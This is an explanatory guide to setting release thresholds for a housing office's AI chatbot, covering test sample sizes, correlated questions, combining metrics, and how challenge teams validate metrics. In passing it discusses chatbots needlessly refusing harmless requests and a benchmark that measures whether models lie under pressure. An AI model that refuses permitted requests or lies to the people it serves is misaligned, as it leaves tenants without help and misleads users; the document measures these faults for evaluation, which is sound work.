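A fixed limit doesn't depend on how well anything else performs. A law or regulator sometimes sets it, but it usually rests on a judgement about harm. The office might decide that it could find and correct 200 bad answers a month but not 1,000. The senior manager who would have to defend that number to tenants should be responsible for it. Developers can tell her what is achievable, but not what tenants should put up with. IMDA calls the strictest limits "hard-gates". For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, it sets the threshold at zero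 failures on the benchmark, but accepts that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases.

For later versions, the office can require the chatbot to be no worse than the version it replaces. This standard is justified because staff and tenants already know the current version's faults. The responsible AI team should be responsible for the rule, since the developers will apply it to their own updates. The rule needs a margin for the difference in failure rates, because no test can prove that two rates are exactly equal.

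Suppose the old version gives wrong advice on 30 of 1,000 test questions and the new one on 34. Both fail on 20 of the same questions, so 14 failures are unique to the new version and 10 to the old. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing versions question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. The increase is then 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 0.49, against 0.79 if the office compares only the totals. Allowing for chance, the true increase could be as much as 1.2 points. If the office's margin is one point, the new version has not yet passed, although a conventional test would find "no significant difference". A rule that accepted any insignificant difference would be easiest to pass with a very small test. The office also needs a fixed limit on the failure rate, because five updates that are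 each half a point worse add up to 2.5 points.

IMDA considers it reasonable to expect an application that takes over people's work to do it at least as well as they did. The housing office could use its telephone service's rate of wrong advice as the standard, but it would have to measure that rate first. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations have no human baseline. Advisers would need to score call transcripts and chatbot replies using the same definition of wrong advice. The head of the telephone service should be responsible for the baseline, because the developers would benefit from one that showed a high error rate.

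The chatbot and the officers can have equal error rates without serving tenants equally well. An officer who misremembers a deadline misleads the tenants she speaks to that day, whereas the chatbot may give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. But a tenant who hangs up after forty minutes on hold gets no advice, and she does not appear in the call transcripts.

British health and safety law requires many risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This produces a list of measures with prices instead of a single number. If having staff confirm every answer about eviction deadlines would cost £40,000 a year and prevent 200 wrong deadlines, preventing each one would cost £200, and the office could hardly refuse. It might reasonably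 refuse a second filter that cost £150,000 and prevented three minor errors. The person who controls the budget has to be responsible for this decision, and the challenge team should ask which measures were left off the list. The standard works best when the risk must also stay below a fixed limit, because on its own it could excuse a dangerous chatbot that would be expensive to make safe.

When the office has nothing to compare with, IMDA suggests a quick trial on a sample of questions to find a realistic threshold. The office must keep those questions out of the final test, or it will have set the pass mark after seeing some of the answers. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for businesses, takes the same precaution when deciding which cases a system may handle without human review. It sets the cut-off on one group of cases and freezes it before testing on 375 others.

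### How many tests a threshold needs

In the earlier example, the chatbot met the 0.5% limit with four harmful answers in 1,000 because the rule used only the measured rate, 0.4%. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.9% would also give four or fewer harmful answers in 1,000 about 5% of the time, so the office could have released a chatbot that gave harmful advice in 1,800 conversations a month.

A stricter rule requires the test to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the limit. Take a limit of 0.1% and a test that the chatbot passes only if it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, each answer would have a 0.999 chance of being fine, and the chance that n independent answers were all fine would be 0.999ⁿ. That is about 90% for 100 answers and 37% for 1,000. The office wants it to be no more than 5%:

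0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The system must therefore pass about 3,000 tests without a failure. According to the "rule of three", the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3 ÷ n.

The office could instead allow one failure. The chance of no failures or one failure is

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

and this falls to 5% at about 4,750 tests. All the tests in the following table give the same protection against a bad chatbot, but they treat good ones very differently.

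| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 12 | About 19,450 | 82% | Almost 100% |

A chatbot with half the permitted failure rate fails the shortest test nearly four times in five, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails it about a quarter of the time. A good chatbot is less likely to fail a longer test, but advisers would need more than 970 hours to score 19,450 answers, compared with 150 hours for 3,000. Advisers also have to confirm each failure that an AI judge flags, because the judge's false alarms alone would make a result with no failures almost impossible.

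Looser limits need far fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two are enough to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%.

"95% confidence" means that a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. It does not mean that a chatbot that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Suppose the office starts out thinking that true rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. A clean run of 3,000 tests has a 5% chance in the first case and a 22% chance in the second. After a clean run, the office should still put the chance that the true rate is 0.1% at 5 ÷ (5 + 22), or about 18%.

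Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead bases the required strength of evidence on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, an organisation should release only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the system is safe. Starting from even odds between the same two failure rates, reaching that threshold takes about 9,200 clean tests, or about 92,000 if both rates were ten times lower. An office may struggle to say whether an unsafe release is 100 or 30 times worse than a delay, but choosing 95% out of habit still implies an answer.

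Retests raise the chance of passing by luck. If a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% took the zero-failure test five times, with new questions each time, it would have a 23% chance of passing at least once. The criterion should therefore state how many retests the office will allow and what the developers must change before each one.

### When 3,000 tests are worth 1,000

The calculations so far assume independent tests. Developers who need 3,000 questions quickly may write 600 scenarios and put each one in five different wordings. If the chatbot mishandles an eviction notice in one wording, it will probably mishandle it in others, so the fifth wording adds less information than a new scenario would. The usual correction is

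effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of questions, m is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the office has 3,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1,000 effective tests. By the rule of three, a clean run then supports an upper limit of about 0.3%, which means 600 conversations a month instead of 200.

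Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that margins of error widen by a factor of its square root, so a design effect of 1.5 makes them about 22% wider. Kaur warns that the effective number is only an approximation when failures are rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from scenario to scenario. Under that model, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through the 3,000 questions without a failure about 25% of the time, compared with 5% if the questions were independent.

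Published tests can be much more repetitive than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results within a rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and a margin of error that looks like 1.2 percentage points is really 7.5. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on a maths benchmark that repeats the same problems in many languages. The housing office plans to translate its questions for the fairness tests, so it will face the same problem if it pools results across languages into one overall rate.

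Rewordings and repeated runs still help judge individual questions, but they can't replace the missing scenarios. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small Llama model gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. Three runs reduced this to 5%.

Developers also need to report which unit they counted. In Kaur's example, the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so readers cannot work out what share of responses were harmful. Users need that figure because they receive individual responses.

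### The test's questions and the wider set they stand for

Even with independent questions, the office has to decide what it wants its results to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have contained.

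If the office keeps a list of 30 cases that must never fail, it needs the chatbot's accuracy on those cases. The only uncertainty in that figure comes from the chatbot answering differently on different runs, and more runs will reduce it. To decide whether to release the chatbot, the office needs the generalized figure. That estimate also varies with which questions the developers happened to pick, and rerunning the same questions cannot remove this source of uncertainty.

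Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says the margins of error on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy (on a wider set of similar questions) than for benchmark accuracy (on the benchmark's own questions). Some pairs of models might differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. A buyer who saw supplier A do better on the test could then be wrong to expect it to do better on similar questions.

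The publication also demonstrates a method that few AI evaluators use, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version,

log-odds of a correct answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The method treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider set and estimates them from all the models' results together. When its assumptions hold, its estimates of generalized accuracy are similar to those from simpler averages but have narrower margins of error. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions, but the simpler averages require fewer.

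The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The averages hid this difference, which resembles that between a chatbot that always fails the tenth question and one that errs at random. The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they had little relation to the question writers' own difficulty ratings.

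For the housing office, the method would be most useful for comparing suppliers on wrong advice. It would help less with harmful advice, because a run with no failures provides almost no information for estimating difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops a similar approach for comparing more than two models and tries it on six models and 1,497 questions. Neither method can show that the test questions resemble what tenants ask.

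### Combining the results

The office has to reach one decision from the twelve metrics on its sheet. Developers of the most advanced models have not settled how to do this either. In their safety frameworks, they mostly judge each risk separately, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that rules for accepting several risks together are often missing or only implied.

A weighted average is the simplest rule and can be the most dangerous. Suppose the chatbot scores 99 out of 100 for safety, 97 for truthfulness, 95 for fairness, 94 for oversight and 60 for privacy, because it gave away a tenant's details in 40% of attempts. With equal weights, the average is 89, which passes a mark of 85. Doubling the weight on privacy lowers the average to 84.2, and the chatbot fails. But if staff answered tenants faster and raised the oversight score to 100, the average would rise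 to 85.2 and the chatbot would pass again, even though it leaked details as often as before.

The office could judge the chatbot by its worst score, which here is 60. This requires a common scale, because 95% may be a good score for handling harmless requests but a terrible one for privacy. One solution is to divide each failure rate's upper limit by its threshold. The chatbot passes if the largest ratio is no more than 1, which is the same as requiring it to meet every threshold.

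For release, the safest requirement is that a system pass in every domain. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed control system for high-impact generative AI, keeps an AI system offline unless its estimated risk is within the limit in every domain and independent safety and security approvers have signed off. While the AI system is running, SAGE uses the highest of several risk scores to set how cautiously the system treats a request.

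Requiring a system to meet every threshold can reject good systems. If a good chatbot had a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, it would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore separates mandatory gates from diagnostic metrics, which developers use to find faults. It recommends setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then making the system as useful as possible within those caps. A weighted average is reasonable at that second stage, for example to choose between two suppliers whose systems have passed every gate.

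A fairness threshold based on the ratio of correct answers can pass a system that gives one group far more wrong answers than another. *Measuring What Matters* mentions a common rule of thumb from hiring and similar decisions, under which the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. Applied to correct answers, this rule would pass a chatbot that is right 97% of the time in English and 91% in Spanish, because 91 ÷ 97 is about 94%. Spanish-speaking tenants would get wrong answers three times as often, 9% of the time compared with 3%. It is safer to require every group to meet the same limit on wrong answers.

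### Severity and trade-offs

Because the harmful-advice rate counts every failure equally, the office should set a separate, lower limit for severe failures. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy may pass its threshold even if the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous.

Suppose the limit for severe failures is 0.01% of conversations, or 20 a month. By the rule of three, the office would need about 30,000 clean tests on ordinary questions to show that the chatbot meets it. If emergencies make up 1% of conversations, the office can test them separately. About 300 clean tests would show that the chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies, or 0.01% of all conversations. This works only if severe failures never happen outside the conversations the office counted as emergencies, and the office might miss a tenant who mentions a smell of gas at the end of a message about rent.

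Twenty such failures a month would still be too many if the office could cheaply prevent most of them. For example, it could add a simple program that displays the emergency number whenever a message mentions gas, fire or flooding. Doing so would apply the "reasonably practicable" standard even when failures are below the fixed limit. For the rarest harms, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

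Thresholds for different goals can also conflict. With a strict filter, the chatbot might give harmful advice in 0.05% of answers but refuse 12% of harmless requests that mention violence or poison. With a looser filter, the figures might be 0.2% and 3%. If the limits are 0.1% and 5%, neither setting passes. The developers could improve the filter, or the office could limit what the chatbot handles by sending every message about violence to staff. If the senior manager relaxes one of the limits instead, she should have to say which tenants will be worse off.

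### Release criteria in use

Published criteria from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much failure they allow. IMDA describes Litmus, a service that Singapore's government agencies use to test their chatbots with 1,600 prompts. By default, a chatbot passes if at least 95% of its responses are safe, but each agency can change this threshold. Many of the prompts are designed to provoke a bad answer, so a 5% failure rate does not mean that one citizen in twenty gets one. A single failure on a high-stakes subject, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

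*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release process for an AI research application with five thresholds, including task success of at least 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%. The paper calls the safety threshold "near-zero tolerance", but it allows one safety failure in every 20 test cases.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI's release criteria include that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and has a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. These numbers are at least clear enough for outsiders to criticise. The review objects to vaguer parts of the company's framework, such as a statement that it "may" shut a system down "if we determine" that the risk of catastrophe has risen unjustifiably.

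Other organisations prescribe the decision point but not the threshold. The US Defense Department's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, an introduction to its older toolkit, labels certain questions as gates for projects to address before the next stage. Each project defines its own thresholds. This makes use of the project's knowledge of its own work, but it also lets the people under pressure to deliver set the pass mark.

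A numerical threshold such as 0.1% can be less precise than it looks, because the office's failure rate can double with a different definition of failure and change again with a different scorer or mix of questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries to estimate failures in use. In its comparison, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1%, so the gap between the two models depended on which of these counted as failures.

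*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) replies that a numerical framework is useful mainly for its structure. It estimates, in dollars, how much harm advanced models could add through cyberattacks under different forms of release. The figures are illustrative, but anyone can see the assumptions behind them and replace those with better data. The reply is persuasive about structure, but the paper also concludes that, as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded its proposed limit for acceptable harm, and that conclusion depends on the figures.

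Vaguer criteria would postpone the choice of a pass mark until people had seen the results and had a launch date to meet, without making the office's evidence any more certain. Broad grades still need cut-offs, such as the one between A and B in Singapore's testing tool, which converts a final score into a rating from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. A better safeguard is to use round numbers, apply them to the upper limit of the failure rate and publish the definition beside them. The office can also calculate whether a different reasonable definition would change the decision.

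### The completed thresholds

The housing office can now fill in the last column of its metric sheet. The office uses the departure definition of wrong advice, which is easier to apply to both the chatbot and telephone staff. The table also gives the basis for each number and what happens if the chatbot fails to meet it.

| Goal | Concept | Threshold | Basis | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful advice | At most 1 failure in 4,750 ordinary questions and none in 300 emergencies | Fixed limits of 0.1% and 1%, then as low as reasonably practicable | No release |
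| Safety | Needless refusal | At most 2 refusals in 105 harmless requests | Fixed limit of 5% | Fix and retest |
| Truthfulness | Materially wrong advice | At most 1 percentage point above telephone staff, with 95% confidence | Human service | No release |
| Truthfulness | Unsupported statements | At most 2% of factual sentences | Trial sample | Fix within a month of release |
| Truthfulness | Guessing | At most 2 answers to 105 unanswerable questions | Fixed limit of 5% | Fix and retest |
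| Fairness | Unequal service | Every group separately meets the limits for wrong advice and needless refusal | Same limits for everyone | No release |
| Privacy | Disclosure of personal details | No leaks in 300 separate attempts | Hard gate | No release |
| Privacy | Access to one's own details | At most 2 failures in 105 legitimate requests | Fixed limit of 5% | Fix and retest |
| Reliability | Repeated correctness | pass^4 of at least 90%; later versions at most 1 point lower | Trial sample, then previous version | Fix within a month of release |
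| Oversight | Detection of errors | At least 80 of 100 planted errors found | Fixed limit | Retrain reviewers and retest |
| Oversight | Wrong approval and wrong rejection | At most 20% of faulty answers approved and 10% of sound answers rejected | Fixed limits | Retrain reviewers and retest |
| Oversight | Access to a person | At least 95% of requests answered within an hour | Telephone service | No release |

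The senior manager signs and dates the sheet before the developers run the tests. IMDA allows organisations to adjust a threshold afterwards, in either direction, if they have evidence for the change and document it. For example, the office might accept more unsupported statements if it had since added a link to the guidance beside every answer, but not merely because the chatbot had scored 2.3%.

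## How responsible AI and challenge teams review the measurements

The senior manager who signs the housing office's metric sheet relies on twelve metrics that the developers mostly chose themselves. She has no time to check each one, so she needs people who will look for mistakes and can get them fixed. US banks organised this kind of criticism well before generative AI existed, because they lend and trade based on statistical models that can be wrong.

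### Effective challenge

In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to subject their models to "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

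Challengers have a stronger incentive to look for faults when they work apart from the people who built the model, and when pay and workplace culture reward criticism. Competence means enough technical knowledge to follow the work and criticise it. The definition also requires enough influence that others cannot ignore the challengers, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

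The Federal Reserve and OCC were wary of leaving the review of a model to the people who use it. Users mostly question what affects their own results, and they are less likely to dispute an error in their favour. If the chatbot halves calls to the housing office, for example, the head of the telephone service may not ask how many tenants stopped calling because they gave up.

The two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge by people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed. However, the agencies now put less weight on separate teams and consider the rigour of a review more important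 than where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents that take actions because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence". One of its sixteen components is "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", and the OCC suggests more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner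 may therefore ask who challenged a bank's chatbot, but neither document requires the bank to have had anyone challenge it.

The housing office can use the same conditions as a bank to judge its own challenge team, a benefits adviser and a data analyst from another department. The adviser knows the rules and the analyst can read the scoring program, so together they are competent. They are independent as long as neither reports to someone whose bonus or reputation depends on the launch. They probably lack influence, since both are junior to the manager in charge of the project. The office can give them influence by barring the chatbot's release while a serious objection has no written answer. If the senior manager overrules an objection, she signs her reasons.

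### Seven questions about one weak metric

Suppose the developers argue that the chatbot is safe because 99% of its answers to a public prompt set score below 0.5 on a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for how rude, hateful or threatening it seems. This evidence looks credible because outsiders wrote both the prompts and the classifier.

The challenge team can test a safety metric with the seven kinds of validity in Wallach and colleagues' four-level framework. Nobody can observe safety directly, so there is no agreed set of correct labels to compare the metric with, and reviewers have to use several kinds of evidence instead. The table lists a question to ask the developers about each kind of validity.

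| Validity | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Would people who know the subject accept this as a measure of the concept? | Comments from an adviser and a tenant on the definition and 20 scored answers |
| Content | Which parts of the concept does the metric cover, and which does it miss? | The definition set beside the scoring rules, part by part; an audit of the scoring program |
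| Convergent | Does it agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? | Experts' scores for the same answers |
| Discriminant | Can it be told apart from measures of other things? | Scores for the same answers on tone, length or subject |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know about the concept? | Results from a version of the system that developers have deliberately made worse |
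| Predictive | Do its scores forecast anything outside the test? | Scores of past answers, matched with complaints or corrections |
| Consequential | What will people do because of this number, and who could lose by it? | Interviews with those affected; refusal rates before and after developers began working to improve the score |

The toxicity line's face validity looks doubtful once the adviser reads some of the answers behind it. "You have two months to appeal" is polite and would score close to zero, but if the guidance allows one month, a tenant could lose her benefit by relying on it. Anybody can do this check in an hour, but it is subjective, so Wallach and colleagues want other evidence to go with it.

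To check content validity, the reviewers compare the metric with the office's definition of harmful advice, which covers advice that would put someone at risk of injury or cause the loss of a home or a benefit. The classifier detects rudeness, hatred and threats, so it misses nearly all such advice. The reviewers should also ask whether the calculation makes sense. Counting the answers below 0.5 treats a sarcastic remark at 0.51 and a death threat at 0.99 as equally bad. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds that a bug in a scoring program left one indicator out of the total. They also recommend asking people with direct experience of the harm. Disabled people, for instance, might object that a measure of demeaning text overlooks answers that call them "inspirational".

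To check convergent validity, advisers could score 500 of the chatbot's answers using the office's own definition. Suppose they find 20 harmful answers and the classifier flags five others. The advisers and the classifier agree on 475 answers, or 95%, even though they never agree that an answer is harmful. A developer could report the 95%, and it would look like strong support for the classifier.

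Discriminant validity matters because a housing chatbot has to discuss rats, sewage and violent partners. The developers could collect helpful answers on those subjects and see whether they score worse than wrong answers about rent. If they do, the classifier is reacting to unpleasant words. Some overlap between measures of related concepts is normal. Demeaning text is often hostile, so Wallach and colleagues would be suspicious if measures of the two were nearly identical or completely unrelated. They also mention maths benchmarks on which models' results correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data, a frequency that should be unrelated to mathematical reasoning.

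The test of hypothesis validity is probably the most useful for the effort it takes. Everyone in the office expects the chatbot to give worse advice without its store of guidance. The developers can disconnect the store, ask the same questions again and compare the results. If 99% of the answers still score below 0.5, the metric can't detect damage that everyone agrees is serious.

Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts events outside the test. The office has years of emails from housing officers and knows which ones led to complaints that it upheld. It could run those emails through the classifier before the chatbot exists. If the emails behind the complaints score no worse than the rest, a low toxicity score is weak evidence that the chatbot's messages won't lead to similar complaints. Each score has to help forecast what happened to a particular tenant, whereas the hypothesis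 test of disconnecting the guidance only checks that the overall result moves in the expected direction.

Finally, the reviewers ask about the consequences of using the measurement. Developers told to raise the 99% might block any message containing abuse, and then a tenant who quotes her neighbour's racist insults would get no help. Wallach and colleagues worry similarly about suppressing demeaning text, since people sometimes ask a chatbot to help them write about abuse they have suffered. A manager who reads "99% safe" might also decide that staff no longer need to review transcripts.

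The developers could keep the metric under the name "abusive language", using prompts based on tenants' own messages. It should not count as evidence about harmful advice. Even if it measured harmful advice perfectly, the remaining 1% would be 2,000 conversations a month.

The seven kinds of validity overlap. For example, Wallach and colleagues use the omission of common slurs to illustrate both face and content validity. They don't specify how much evidence is enough, but they ask for more when the stakes are higher and for a new check whenever someone uses the metric in a new setting. A team with two days should therefore start with the adviser's reading, the comparison with the definition and the disconnected guidance. If the metric leaves out most of the concept, as this one does, the team doesn't need to spend weeks matching scores with complaints.

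### Checking the arithmetic

A metric can be aimed at the right concept and still have a bad formula. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, looked back on their studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, which suggest things such as jobs or scientific papers. Researchers have used more than 30 of these metrics, and some turned out to have mathematical flaws. The paper offers five questions for anyone designing a metric:

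- Which inputs would make the calculation invalid?
- What range can the scores take, and how should people interpret it?
- Which inputs produce the lowest and highest scores?
- How much does the score move when the input changes?
- Does an existing metric already lead to the same conclusion?

Division by zero is the most common invalid calculation to look for. The housing office divides unsupported factual sentences by all factual sentences, but the answer "Please contact your housing officer" contains no factual sentences, so its rate is 0 ÷ 0. Suppose the developers average the rates for 100 answers. Sixty answers are evasive and have no rate, and the other 40 average 5%. If the program counts the evasive answers as zero, the average is 2%, which just meets the office's limit. If it leaves them out, the average is 5% and the chatbot fails. The programmer who chose how to treat evasive answers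 may not have realised this was a policy decision. The developers could avoid the problem by adding up the sentences from all the answers before dividing, provided that at least one answer contains a factual sentence.

The range of a score matters because people tend to assume it runs from 0 to 1. Rampisela and colleagues describe a metric on which 0 should mean perfectly fair and 1 completely unfair, but no possible input scores below 0.3 or above 0.6. A reader who sees 0.5 would think the system was middling. The usual correction is

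rescaled score = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

which gives (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3), or 0.67. The system is two thirds of the way to the worst result the metric can give.

Some of the fairness metrics also stayed close to zero however unfair the recommendations were, so almost any system looked good. The toxicity classifier may have the same fault when it scores official prose. The reviewers can ask for the highest score that any housing answer has received. If it is 0.09, every answer has fallen well below the cut-off of 0.5, and the 99% figure would hold even if the answers became much worse.

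The office's reliability metric, pass^4, has the opposite problem at one end of its range. With ten runs of a question, ten correct answers give a score of 100%, nine give 60%, eight give 33%, and three or fewer give zero. The first wrong answer therefore lowers the score by 40 points, but the score stays at zero if the number of correct answers falls from three to none. That may suit an office that wants dependable answers, but the manager should know this before she reacts to a sudden drop on one question.

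Rampisela and colleagues also found that measuring fairness between groups could not replace measuring fairness between individuals. The office could have identical error rates in English and Spanish even if a few tenants with unusual tenancies got nearly all the wrong answers.

The evidence behind the five questions comes from recommender systems, and the paper does not test the questions on chatbots. They are still worth asking because an analyst can answer most of them in an afternoon by applying the formula to a perfect set of answers, a terrible set and an empty set.

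### Planting failures

The office already plans to test its staff by hiding errors in transcripts, and the reviewers can test a metric the same way. They write 50 bad answers, mix them with several hundred good ones, and put them all through the normal scoring process without telling the scorers. If the metric catches 38 of the 50, its catch rate is 76%.

Fifty answers are a small sample, so the true catch rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, called the Wilson interval, is

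[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted failures and z is 1.96. For 38 out of 50 it runs from about 63% to 86%. With 200 planted failures and the same catch rate, it would narrow to between 70% and 81%.

Suppose the metric then flags 2% of the chatbot's answers as bad. If it raises no false alarms, the real figure is about 2% ÷ 0.76, or 2.6%, but uncertainty in the catch rate alone means it could be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.2%. The good answers in the mix are there to reveal false alarms.

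Planting failures is most useful when real ones are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a test of 3,000 answers contains about three failures, far too few to show how well the scorers recognise them. But the result depends on which failures the reviewers plant, so they should report it separately for each type of failure.

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong eligibility | 12 | 11 |
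| Wrong deadline | 13 | 12 |
| Wrong amount | 13 | 13 |
| Missing referral | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 38 |

In this invented result, the scorers are good at spotting false statements but bad at noticing omissions. If most of the chatbot's real failures were missing referrals, the metric would catch closer to one in six failures than three in four. The overall 76% applies only to a chatbot that makes the four kinds of mistake in the same proportions as the reviewers did.

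The planted failures should also vary in how obvious they are. In *Litmus*, a study of metrics designed by AI, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took ten outputs in each of three fields, damaged them at five levels of severity and checked whether the metrics gave them lower scores. The housing office could do this by changing a benefit of £84.60 a week to £84, then £80, then £62. All three are failures under the office's definition, so if the scorers catch only £62, they are in practice using a looser definition than the one on the sheet.

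The toxicity classifier would probably catch none of the 50, since a wrong deadline isn't toxic. By the rule of three, catching 0 out of 50 would put its catch rate below about 6%. This result might persuade a sceptical developer faster than an argument about content validity.

The challenge team should write the planted answers, or take them from old complaints, because the developers know too well what the scorers look for. Afterwards someone has to remove the planted answers from the data, or 50 mistakes the chatbot did not make will be counted against it.

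### Who reviews, when, and what stops a release

On a smaller scale, the housing office can separate measuring the system from building it, as Microsoft does, but it should bring in the reviewers before there are results to dispute.

The responsible AI team reads the draft metric sheet first. It checks that every goal has a metric, and that every metric has a definition, a population, a scorer and a threshold. This is mostly a check for completeness, and the toxicity entry would pass it. The challenge team then chooses the three or four entries that matter most to the release and disputes them in detail. It does this before the senior manager signs, when changing a definition requires a meeting rather than a repeated test. After the test, the same two people review the planted failures, the arithmetic and anything the developers changed during the process.

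The office could let an objection stop a release only if it concerns a metric marked "No release" on the sheet and the developers cannot answer it with evidence. The missing referrals are an example, because emergency advice depends on referrals. The developers might respond by rewriting the scorers' guidelines. The reviewers would then plant 12 new cases of missing referrals and count how many the scorers caught. An objection to the wording of a lesser metric could go on a list with a date and the name of the person who will deal with it.

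Sometimes an organisation needs to release a system before its review is finished. US bank supervisors expect validation before a model's first use, but the Federal Reserve allows exceptions for urgent business needs. In that case it recommends explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If a winter storm floods the repairs line, the office might release the chatbot for repairs only, keep benefits questions with staff and finish the review while the chatbot is running. It would need to set an end date for this exception, or the temporary release could become permanent by default.

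Teams also have to repeat reviews after significant changes. For the OCC's framework, Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may document before deployment and again after a material change: what the system is designed to do and not to do, which data it may use, and when a person has to review its work or suspend the system. Connecting the housing chatbot to tenants' rent accounts would be such a change, even if the language model stayed the same.

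### Question banks and box-ticking

A question bank, a collection of questions for people assessing a system, makes two reviewers with only a few days less likely to forget something. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has published one for responsible AI. It links broad questions to more detailed ones, so a reviewer can start with a general question and go further where the answer is worrying. A shared bank also makes it possible to compare projects, because each team has faced the same questions. It also makes it easier for an inexperienced reviewer to ask an awkward question, since the question comes from the list.

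Bank examiners are taking a similar approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the umbrella group for US state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of the country's banks, published material for inspecting AI. It includes questions, documents and risk tiers. Asking for documents as well as answers is sensible. The developers of the toxicity line could truthfully answer "yes" if asked whether they had tested for safety, but they would struggle to produce the definition of harmful advice that their metric was based on.

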